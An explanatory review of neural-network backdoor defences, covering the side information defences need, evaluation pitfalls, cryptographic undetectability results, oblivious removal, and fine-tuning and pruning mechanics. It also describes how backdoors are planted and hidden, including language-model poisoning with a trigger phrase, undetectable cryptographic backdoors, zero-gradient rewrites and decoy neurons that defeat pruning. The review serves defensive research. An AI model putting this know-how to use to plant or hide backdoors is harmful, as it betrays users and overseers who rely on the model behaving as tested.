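# What backdoor defences for neural networks need to know in advance

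## Backdoors, their removal and what the defender may know

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden association between a trigger in the input and an output that an attacker chose. The trigger may be a patch of pixels, a word, a phrase or some subtler condition. The network behaves normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives the target output. This output is a wrong label for a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes) and a particular text, image or kind of behaviour for a generative model.

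Attackers insert most backdoors through training. A network computes its answers using many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network reproduces the answers in a set of examples. Anyone who can add examples or who runs the training can teach the network a rule alongside the intended ones.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the usual illustration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that distinguished stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. After training on the mixture, the network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the stickered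 copies. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

That gap of 0.7 points makes backdoors hard to notice. A buyer normally checks a model on held-out images with known labels, and none of those images carries the sticker. The same attack works on language models. Li, Yang and colleagues (*CSO-LLM*, 2026) added the phrase "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative film reviews in a fine-tuning set and labelled those reviews positive. Adding the phrase to negative test reviews then made the model classify every one as positive, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews was 90.9%, compared with 92% for a copy trained on clean data.

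### What removal means and how to measure it

Write f for the backdoored model, f′ for the repaired one, and τ(x) for the input x with the trigger inserted. Removal then has two conditions:

f′(τ(x)) ≈ f(x) and f′(x) ≈ f(x).

The repaired model f′ should respond to a triggered input as the backdoored model f would if the trigger were absent, and to every other input as f does. If f mistakes a muddy stop sign for a warning sign, f′ may therefore do the same. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) states this goal for language models, using probability distributions over responses instead of single labels.

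Experimenters usually report two simpler numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target output. Utility is how well the model performs on ordinary inputs after the defence, which for a classifier mostly means accuracy. Suppose an evaluator has 200 photographs of stickered stop signs and 1,000 of ordinary signs. Before repair, the model reads 180 of the stickered signs as speed limits and gets 900 of the ordinary ones right, so the ASR is 90% and the accuracy is 90%. After repair, it reads 10 stickered signs as speed limits and gets 880 ordinary ones right, so the ASR falls to 5% and the accuracy to 88%.

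Suppose the repaired model classifies 150 of the other 190 stickered signs as stop signs and 40 as warning signs. The ASR is still 5%, because "warning" is not the target class, but by the formal definition the removal has failed on those 40 signs. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) compared repair methods for image classifiers and found that most lowered the ASR without fully recovering the correct class.

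The right floor for the ASR can also be above zero, because ordinary mistakes count as successes. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) measures the ASR only on test inputs from outside the target class, since a positive review labelled "positive" is not evidence of a backdoor. Even so, in one of its tests a model fine-tuned without any poison had an ASR of 9.87% because it misread some negative reviews as positive. A defence that lowered the ASR to 10% in that test would have left almost none of the backdoor's effect to remove.

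Utility matters because a low ASR alone is easy to achieve. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) point out in *Pick your Poison* that resetting all the weights removes any backdoor but also makes the model useless. Smaller losses of utility are harder to spot. Kim and colleagues tested one fine-tuning defence that cut the average ASR of a four-billion-parameter Gemma model from 99.5% to 5%, but it also reduced the model's measured capability by about 15% and raised its rate of harmful responses by almost 20 points. Measuring utility in generative models therefore requires several measures: scores on knowledge and reasoning tests, behaviour on harmful requests, and how much the model's next-word probabilities have changed on clean prompts.

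### Four families of defence

Fine-tuning defences continue training the suspect model on clean data, meaning examples with no trigger and with correct labels or responses. This is meant to change the weights enough to remove the backdoor while preserving performance on the ordinary task.

Pruning defences delete or zero the parts of the network that seem to implement the backdoor. Defenders often look for neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs, since these may respond only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues saw something similar in their traffic-sign network, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger sticker was present.

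Probing defences look at activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. They fit a simple classifier, or find a direction in the space of activations, that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. The plainest such direction is the mean activation on triggered inputs minus the mean on ordinary inputs. (Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, use "probing" more loosely, for methods that run clean data through a model to examine it.)

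Model editing changes chosen weights directly, usually with a closed-form formula and without retraining. If b is a unit vector along the backdoor direction and W is a weight matrix that feeds the activations, the edit W′ = W − b(bᵀW) removes the component of the matrix's output along b. Kim and colleagues build on this edit and add terms that protect the model's refusals of harmful requests.

The families mix freely. A defender may prune and then fine-tune, or use a probe to find the direction that an edit removes.

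### Side information

None of these defences works from the suspect model alone. We can write a repair procedure as R(model, I), where I is the side information, meaning anything else the defence must be given or must assume to be true. Lukas and Kerschbaum define their repair step in nearly this form, as a function of the model's weights and a small set of trusted, labelled images. Chen and colleagues use the term "side information" for clean data from the user's task, known triggers or targets, and details of the task domain.

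| Kind of information | What the defender has or assumes | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Trigger-free inputs with correct answers | 500 traffic-sign photographs that the user took and labelled |
| Trigger | The pattern and how the attacker inserts it | "A yellow square near the bottom of the sign" |
| Target output | What the model does when triggered | "Whatever the trigger is, the answer will be *speed limit*" |
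| Task type | The kind of job the model will do | "It picks one of three labels; it does not write free text" |
| Clean reference model | A model known or assumed to be free of the backdoor | The original release, from before a third party fine-tuned it |
| Labelled activations | Internal activations marked by the state that produced them | Activations from 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it, each marked |

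Assumptions belong in I along with files. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) assumes that each attack has one target class and one trigger pattern. *Selective Amnesia* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that its small clean set follows the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. I is never empty, because even a method that takes no data relies on an assumption about how backdoors show up in weights or activations.

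Chen and colleagues compare fourteen earlier removal methods. By their count, ten need clean data from the task for which the user will deploy the model, two need to know the target output, and all but one need to know the type of task. Their comparison has no column for the trigger, although they note that one of the ten, an editing method called ROME, works against a backdoor only if the defender can supply pairs of triggered and desired behaviour. Such counts depend on which kinds of information the compiler thought to list.

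Side information is easy to confuse with access, which is what the defender can inspect: the weights, the activations, perhaps the training data. Access to the weights lets a defender compute the activations for any input, but it does not show which inputs carry a trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) separates the two in its formal set-up, where the defender has the full weights and, as a further assumption, a sample of inputs each marked as triggered or not. Similarly, a defender may have the whole poisoned training set without knowing which examples are poisoned.

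Papers use different terms for a defender who has a model's weights but not its training data. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, calls this defender "gray-box" and reserves "white-box" for one who also has the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* uses "white-box" for access to the model's weights, activations and gradients, which it describes as the standard threat model.

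Computing power is a separate matter from what the defender knows. Abad and colleagues used more than 170 days of computing time to test about fifteen defences, and several failed to finish within ten hours on some tasks. A more powerful machine would have helped with that, but it would not have revealed the trigger to the defender.

### What only the evaluator knows

Measuring an ASR requires inserting the real trigger into test inputs. Researchers can do this in a published experiment because they planted the backdoor themselves, but a real defender usually cannot. Lukas and Kerschbaum separate the repair from the measurement by describing the experiment as a game with fixed steps. The repair procedure receives the model and the trusted data and finishes before the evaluator applies the attacker's trigger to fresh images and counts the successes. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), a study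 of backdoors in network-intrusion detectors that many parties train jointly, is similarly careful about a check that uses the attacker's exact trigger. It labels this "oracle knowledge" and reports the result only as an upper bound.

The separation can break down without anyone handing over the trigger. Most defences have settings, such as how many neurons to prune or how long to fine-tune, and somebody has to choose them. Imagine a pruning defence with these results:

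| Share of neurons pruned | Accuracy on clean inputs | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 85% |
| 20% | 88% | 40% |
| 30% | 84% | 4% |

A researcher who sees the whole table picks 30% and reports an ASR of 4%. A user without the trigger sees only the accuracy column, where pruning 30% looks like the worst of the three choices. The researcher used the true trigger to choose the setting behind the published figure, so the trigger is part of I, even if the paper lists clean data as the only requirement.

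*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that the settings of pruning defences have "very strong impacts" on both ASR and clean accuracy. In *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023), the pruning threshold trades accuracy against resistance to the attack, and the study gives 3 as the optimal value against one attack, Blend. A user who does not know which attack to expect cannot choose the threshold that way. Raghuram and colleagues object more generally that tuning a defence on models known to be poisoned makes it a supervised method, meaning that it learns from labelled examples of what it is supposed to find.

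It is hard to say how much of the published success depends on such tuning. Abad and colleagues found that authors mostly set these values by experiment and gave no clear strategy for choosing them in an unfamiliar situation. When they ran the defences at their default settings on ImageNet-1K, a large image collection, all but one either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. This could be because the defaults suit the smaller data sets on which most authors develop their methods, or because ImageNet-1K is harder. Abad and colleagues concede that using default settings probably understated the performance of several defences.

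A defender can choose settings without knowing the attacker's trigger, either by fixing them in advance or by strengthening the defence until clean accuracy falls by some tolerable amount. Lukas and Kerschbaum plant their own backdoor and tune the defence against it, which lets them measure an ASR without the attacker's trigger. Li and colleagues do something similar with copies of the suspect model. Planting a backdoor requires the defender to assume that settings which work on it will also work on the attacker's. That assumption may be wrong, but a real defender can use this method because it doesn't require the trigger.

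### The usual defender

Most of this research is meant for a defender who downloads a finished model and never saw its training data. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) calls this person a "model recipient", who has the model's parameters but took no part in training, unlike a trainer, who controls the data and the training process. Xiang and colleagues give the example of someone using a phone app that contains a classifier. Li and colleagues give the examples of a firm that buys a model without rights to its data and a small company that adapts a large general-purpose model to its own needs. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% operate after training and 33% during it.

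Researchers commonly assume that this defender has a little clean data. This is a fairly mild assumption for a classifier, since anyone who means to rely on a model needs examples to test it on. Zhu and colleagues add that public benchmarks from trusted sources can serve. The data need not come from the model's training set. Xiang and colleagues, for example, imagine a trainer and a user who have separate databases of dog breeds.

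The defender often does not know whether a model has a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues call their approach "blind" because the user applies it to any suspect model, infected or not. An evaluation of such a method should therefore include any damage it does to clean models. Abad and colleagues found that many defences noticeably lowered the accuracy of models that had no backdoor. Li and colleagues conclude that a user should attempt repair only after detecting a backdoor.

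Assumptions about the defender's knowledge vary more than the phrase "standard threat model" suggests. In the settings used by Li and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, the defender starts work after training and can read every weight. Li and colleagues also provide a few clean examples, but no knowledge of the trigger and no clean model for comparison. Kim and colleagues withhold the original model and the training data, but assume that somebody has already identified the trigger and how to insert it. An ASR from one setting is therefore weak evidence of what a defender could achieve in the other.

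## Why every defence needs some assumption

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest argument that even a defence that takes no data must rely on some assumption. Cryptographers and learning theorists have proved related limits and have also found conditions under which a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody could detect.

### A trigger can be an ordinary feature

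The argument has four premises:

1. An attacker may use any pattern as a trigger, including one that already occurs in ordinary data.
2. Ordinary data also contain patterns that work like triggers, although no attacker put them there.
3. A detection procedure treats identical data identically. If an attack and an innocent process could both have produced a data set, the procedure must be wrong in one of the two cases.
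4. Only knowledge of what innocent data look like, or of what attackers do, can break the tie.

It follows that every defence assumes something about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers write it down.

To support the first premise, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class pushed the prediction towards "cat". They needed no tampering to support the second premise. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers has a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. On the fourth premise, statisticians who clean contaminated data often assume that the genuine points follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, but nobody has a comparable description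 of photographs.

Imagine a collection of pet photographs, half cats and half dogs, in which 20 animals wear hats and all 20 are cats. Perhaps the pictures came from a website where people dress up their cats. Or perhaps an attacker edited hats onto 20 cats, so skilfully that the files are the same as the website's would have been. By Bayes' rule,

odds of attack after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | attack) / P(data | no attack).

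If these files are equally likely with or without an attack, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a user who thought an attack had a 1% chance should still think so. Inspecting a network trained on the files doesn't help either, because the same training run on the same files gives the same network.

Now suppose the user learns that owners at this source put hats on dogs as often as on cats. The chance that 20 innocent hats would all be on cats is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If an attack would almost certainly produce this pattern, the odds of an attack rise from 99 to 1 against to about 10,000 to 1 in favour. The fact about owners is side information, which the user could not have learned from the 20 files.

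It is reasonable to require that a hat never change the classifier's answer from dog to cat, no matter who added the hats. But antlers are good evidence of a deer, and a repair that made the classifier ignore them would reduce its accuracy on real photographs. Somebody has to decide which features the classifier may use, and that decision is an assumption about the task.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that universal detection, with no knowledge of the adversary, is impossible unless the data can take only a very small number of values. The paper adds that detection can still work in specific scenarios, as it already has.

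### What earlier defences took for granted

Khaddaj and colleagues group earlier defences, most of which clean a training set, by the assumption each relies on. An attacker can try to defeat a defence by violating its assumption.

| Assumption | How a defence uses it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have different activations | Flags outliers among the activations | An attacker who knows the defence makes the activations blend in |
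| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | Searches for patterns of that form | The attacker uses something larger but natural-looking, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones | Removes examples that don't help the rest | The attacker keeps the correct labels on the poisoned images, which may then help |
| Features found in many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Trains models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

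According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defences that look for local or low-level anomalies still often fail against accessories, background objects and other meaningful triggers. Defences that work against these triggers typically need more, such as access to the training process or prior knowledge of what the image classes should contain.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be a model's average score for the given label on examples with some feature, after training on exactly k other examples that have it. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example,

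s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Suppose the attacker poisoned p examples and each model trains on a random fraction α of the data. The assumption is that, at k = αp, the trigger's strength exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by some margin δ. This is appealing because it is tied to the attack's success. For an attack to work, g must rise somewhere between k = 0, where it is low, and k = p, where it is high. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's trigger.

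The method's accuracy can depend on how much of the data each network is trained on. For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, 100,000 small networks were trained on random subsets of the data to test how well estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, seven attacks scored between 97 and 99.9. The eighth, with 5% of the images poisoned, scored 60.9. Half of its poisoned images were already enough for a network to learn the trigger, so adding more had little effect at the point where the method measured strength. Training on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 99.3.

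They found that problem by looking at the strength of the true trigger, which a real defender could not do. Those scores also use the true list of poisoned images. The practical version has to search for those images, and it scored between 74.4 and 95.5. It was still an effective defence. In the first setting, discarding the most suspicious tenth of the images and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1%. But it needs the training set, which the usual recipient of a finished model does not have.

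### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In the hat example, the defender cannot decide because the same data could have arisen in two ways. Attackers can also use cryptography to hide a backdoor. The backdoored model then differs from a clean one, but finding the difference would take an infeasible amount of computation.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier h̃ and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, to produce an application x′ that gets the opposite decision, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing.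 An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The company therefore hides the backdoor's existence from the bank, and the paper's proof covers any bank with realistic computing power.

The result depends heavily on how much the bank can inspect. If the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers, the result covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist. The company adds a checker for digital signatures, which are strings that only a key holder can produce but anyone can verify. The classifier treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and changes its answer if the signature is valid. The bank's test applications will almost never contain a valid signature. A bank that could read the code might notice the checker, but it still could not find an input that triggers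 it.

The stronger result lets the bank see the weights, the training data and even the random numbers that the company used, but it covers far fewer models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer of cosines, known as random Fourier features:

h(x) = sign Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here training sets only the output weights wᵢ, and the vectors gᵢ stay at their random starting values. The dishonest company draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that the inner product of each gᵢ with the secret key is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding the key to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which flips the sign of each term and so the sign of the sum. Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) on which post-quantum cryptography also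 relies. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which noisy data vary unusually much.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that they can rewrite any network as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and has a gradient of zero for every loss. Fine-tuning such a network by gradient descent doesn't change it, so any backdoor remains. However, a gradient of exactly zero would be easy to notice, so the method works best against a user who doesn't check for it.

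Two papers extend these constructions. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes a version of the cosine backdoor implemented in code. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a construction for deep networks. It requires that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most roughly √(m/n). When m is much smaller than n, even unlimited computing power is of little use to a detector.

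However, that backdoor does less than the loan company's. It is a vector z such that x and x + z get almost the same output although they are far apart, so the attacker can't choose a target output. Every honestly trained model of this type also contains such pairs, and planting the backdoor only means that the trainer knows where to find them. This closely resembles the tennis ball example. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful changes to the input than the key provides.

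*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) applies the sparse PCA idea to pretrained classifiers. Nobody can write down the distribution of ordinary trained networks, so the paper's clean comparison models are made by adding random noise to the weights of a benign network. The proof assumes only that a sound detector would pass these noisy models as clean. The logic is valid, but a detector that rejected all models with such noise would fail the formal test and might still be useful on the models people release.

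### Removal without detection

A user can remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. With enough clean data, the user could eliminate any backdoor by discarding the suspect model and training a new one, but this takes the full resources of training. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, ask when the user can reduce those resources by using the suspect model without carrying over the attacker's choices. They compare the idea to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

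Suppose the correct output is a linear function of a single number, and the suspect model is right almost everywhere. At input 0 the correct output is 3, but the attacker has made the model return 50. The defender queries two random points other than 0, say 2 and 3, receives 7 and 9, and extends the line back to 0 to get 3. Repeating this with new points and taking the median guards against occasional wrong outputs. The attacker could defeat the method by corrupting many more points, but the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

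For inputs with n numbers, the theorem has these conditions:

- The inputs are uniformly distributed over a known, bounded, convex region.
- Some linear function (plus a constant) is within δ/20n of the true label on all but a small share ε of inputs.
- The suspect model is equally accurate.

The repaired answer is then within δ of a reference value for every input, even one the attacker chooses, except with negligible probability. The reference value depends on the data distribution, not on the suspect model. The repair uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n. The accuracy condition is demanding. With 100 input numbers, the suspect model must be accurate to within 0.0005 on nearly all inputs to guarantee an answer to within 1. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have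 a similar result for polynomials, where the loss of precision grows much faster.

They can also rebuild a whole model when the inputs are yes/no values, coded as 1 and −1. Any function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of the inputs, called its Fourier expansion. The method requires uniformly distributed inputs and true labels close to a function whose weights are all either zero or at least τ in size, as in shallow decision trees. Both that function and the suspect model must have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)².

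If τ = 0.3, the allowed error is 0.0025, and no weight in the suspect model can differ from the corresponding weight in the nearby function by more than 0.1. Weights that should be zero stay below 0.1 and the others stay above 0.2, so a cut-off of 0.15 recovers the right list of products whatever the attacker did. The defender takes only this list from the suspect model and estimates new weights from clean labelled data.

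Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their guarantee canonicalisation. In the yes/no case, the repaired model comes from almost exactly the same distribution whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. The repaired model may still make mistakes, but the attacker has almost no influence over which ones. Under the earlier definition of removal, the repaired model must instead give the answers the suspect model would give if the trigger were absent.

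The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or target output, and can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of fresh labelled examples. But the method also depends on the structure of the true labels, which the defender generally has to assume without verifying. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that if the labels follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting a similar number of labelled examples and learning from those.

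An alternative defence in the 2022 paper by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues instead requires the defender to know an upper limit on the size of the trigger. It averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, which neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a bigger trigger.

### When the defender can examine the input

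Some defenders have a specific input in front of them and want to know whether it contains a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution to serve as the trigger.
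3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x* and on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The random draw in the second step gives the defender a chance. Suppose every function answers "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could make the original answer "yes" at x* and the backdoored one answer "yes" somewhere else. Each pair the defender might receive would then look like a function of this kind with a random input, and the defender couldn't tell which function was the original. The hats example has the same ambiguity, but this case is simple enough for a proof.

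With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender draws small samples of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, uses each sample to predict the answer at the given input, and rejects that input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. If the VC dimension is 100 and ε is 1 in 100,000, a sample of about 20,000 inputs has at least an 80% chance of missing every altered input, and predictions from a sample that misses them are wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average.

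The two games from 2024 give the defender different things to work with:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data distribution | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the critical input | Chance | The attacker |
| What the defender receives | The full model, and sample inputs with the model's own labels | Answers to queries and, for some methods, correct labels |
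| What the defender must assume | The class of functions and a limit on ε | The structure of the true labels |
| What the defender produces | A verdict on one input | An answer or model almost free of the attacker's influence |

Limited computation affects whether a defender can detect a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can work efficiently whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions the model belongs to. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the given input follows an unusually long path through the tree. But no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably sized logical circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form of program scrambling, both exist. In the construction behind this result, the attacker builds the original function from a secret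 key and the backdoored one from a damaged copy of that key. A defender with the undamaged key could spot the trigger easily, so information about how someone made the model can help more than access to every weight.

### From proofs to trained networks

Ordinary image and language models are far from meeting the conditions for provable removal. Photographs do not fill a convex region uniformly, and there is little reason to think that "cat" is close to a linear function of pixel values. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and leave open whether broader families of real data would work. The detection game also assumes a random trigger, but the attacker in the traffic-sign experiment chose a yellow sticker.

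The impossibility results show that some attacker could hide a backdoor in some model, but not how often this happens. The white-box constructions also need a trainer who controls the random numbers or the weights, but many attackers can only add bad examples to somebody else's training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that an attacker who relies only on the labels of poisoned examples cannot make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to reconstruct.

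Training on the attacker's examples teaches the model to distinguish triggered inputs from others, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack's success rate and the accuracy of the defender's reconstruction rose together when the attacker's secret was a single position in the input. When the secret was designed to make the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

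The theorem covers reconstructing the trigger rule, which is a separate task from detecting or removing the backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has a marked sample of inputs, and an attacker can make triggered inputs very rare. In practice, defenders get examples from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an attack.

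## How fine-tuning and pruning use clean data

Clean data can help remove a backdoor even though they do not contain the trigger. Defenders use them to measure utility, to find parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive, and to make imitation triggers. Plain fine-tuning uses them as more training examples, and most of the other methods for classifiers began as attempts to make up for its weaknesses.

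### Why plain fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place

Fine-tuning adjusts each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss (the model's error on the training examples) changes with that weight. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Image networks group their neurons into channels, each of which looks for one feature across the whole picture. If wₖⱼ is the weight that carries the activation aⱼ of channel j into the final score for class k, its gradient on one example is

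∂L/∂wₖⱼ = (pₖ − yₖ) · aⱼ.

Here pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

Either factor can be close to zero on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) focuses on aⱼ. A channel that responds only to the trigger has an activation of zero on every clean example, so fine-tuning doesn't change its outgoing weights. If the channel uses ReLUs, its incoming weights don't change either, because a slight change to them still gives an output of zero. Zhu and colleagues focus more on pₖ − yₖ. A well-trained model may already give the correct class a probability of 0.99, which makes this factor −0.01 for the correct class and no larger than 0.01 for any other. Fine-tuning then barely changes any weights, even those of channels that are active on clean data.

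Fine-tuning weakens some backdoors much more than others. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored networks, the ASR fell from 77% to 43.5% in a speech recogniser, from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign detector, and from 100% to 0% in a face recogniser. The backdoor in the face recogniser may have failed because fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which every input passes through, and so alters what reaches an idle channel.

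The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how well fine-tuning works. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, fine-tuned ResNet-18, an image network, on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images after each of six attacks. At a learning rate of 0.01, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.6% to 12.4% and accuracy fell from 94.0% to 90.5%. At 0.02, ASR fell to 3.0% and accuracy to 87.0%. Large updates move the network away from the attacker's weights, but 500 images are too few for it to relearn everything it loses in the process.

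### Pruning idle channels

Fine-Pruning deals with idle channels before it fine-tunes:

1. Run clean data through the network and record the mean activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Set channels to zero one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on the clean data has fallen by more than a chosen amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

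Imagine two traffic-sign networks with four channels each. Channel 3 responds to edges and channel 4 to warning signs. The attacker has put the backdoor in channel 2 of network A and in channel 4 of network B. These are the mean activations on a set of clean signs and on the same signs with stickers:

| Channel | Clean signs, both networks | Stickered signs, network A | Stickered signs, network B |
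|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.00 |

The defender sees only the clean column, which is the same for both networks, and so prunes them in the same order. Removing channel 1 changes nothing. Removing channel 2 cuts network A's ASR from 95% to 2% and leaves its accuracy at 90%, but has no effect on network B. Removing channel 3 would lower either network's accuracy to 80%, so a defender who will accept a loss of up to four points stops after two channels. Network B still has its backdoor, and pruning channel 4 would also make it miss most warning signs.

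Fine-tuning can weaken the backdoor in network B because clean warning signs activate channel 4. Suppose one of them gives a₄ = 3 and the network assigns "speed limit" a probability of 0.05. The gradient on the weight from channel 4 to "speed limit" is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers that weight by 0.015. Many such steps weaken the path that the sticker uses, but the updates shrink as the probability of "speed limit" falls, and they may become negligible while the sticker still works. In network A, a clean sign that leaves channel 2 at zero gives a gradient of 0 on the corresponding weight.

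Liu and colleagues built an attack of the second kind. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then restores the pruned ones as decoys, with lower biases to keep them idle. Against this attack, pruning alone did not reduce the face recogniser's ASR until clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. Pruning and then fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 0% in both the face and speech recognisers. The combination worked less well on the traffic-sign detector, leaving an ASR of 37% against this attack and 29% against the ordinary one, although any wrong class counted as a success for the attacker there.

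Even combining pruning with fine-tuning does not guarantee that the backdoor is removed. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and Liu and colleagues concede that an attacker might find weights that change little when trained on clean data, leaving the backdoor intact. They suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which, with enough noise, amounts to training from scratch.

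### Perturbing neurons to wake the backdoor

Low activation is a crude sign of a backdoor, since many idle neurons are harmless. Wu and Wang instead look for neurons that can cause errors on clean inputs after a small change. If a neuron normally outputs σ(w·h + b), where h is its input and σ is a function such as the ReLU, their method considers

σ((1 + δ) w·h + (1 + ξ) b), with δ and ξ between −ε and ε.

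It then searches over all neurons at once for the values of δ and ξ that most increase the loss on clean data. For example, a ReLU neuron with w·h = 0.5 and b = −0.6 outputs zero. If ε = 0.4, the search can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the bias by 0.6, so the neuron outputs 0.70 − 0.36 = 0.34, as if it had detected something.

In tests on three ResNet-18 networks, the two with backdoors made more errors than the clean one at every value of ε. In most of those errors, the backdoored networks assigned images to the attacker's target class, although none of the images contained a trigger. The clean network's errors mostly went to a different class.

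Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) turns this finding into a repair. It gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies the neuron's weights, and chooses the masks to minimise

α L(m⊙w, b) + (1 − α) max L((m + δ)⊙w, (1 + ξ)⊙b).

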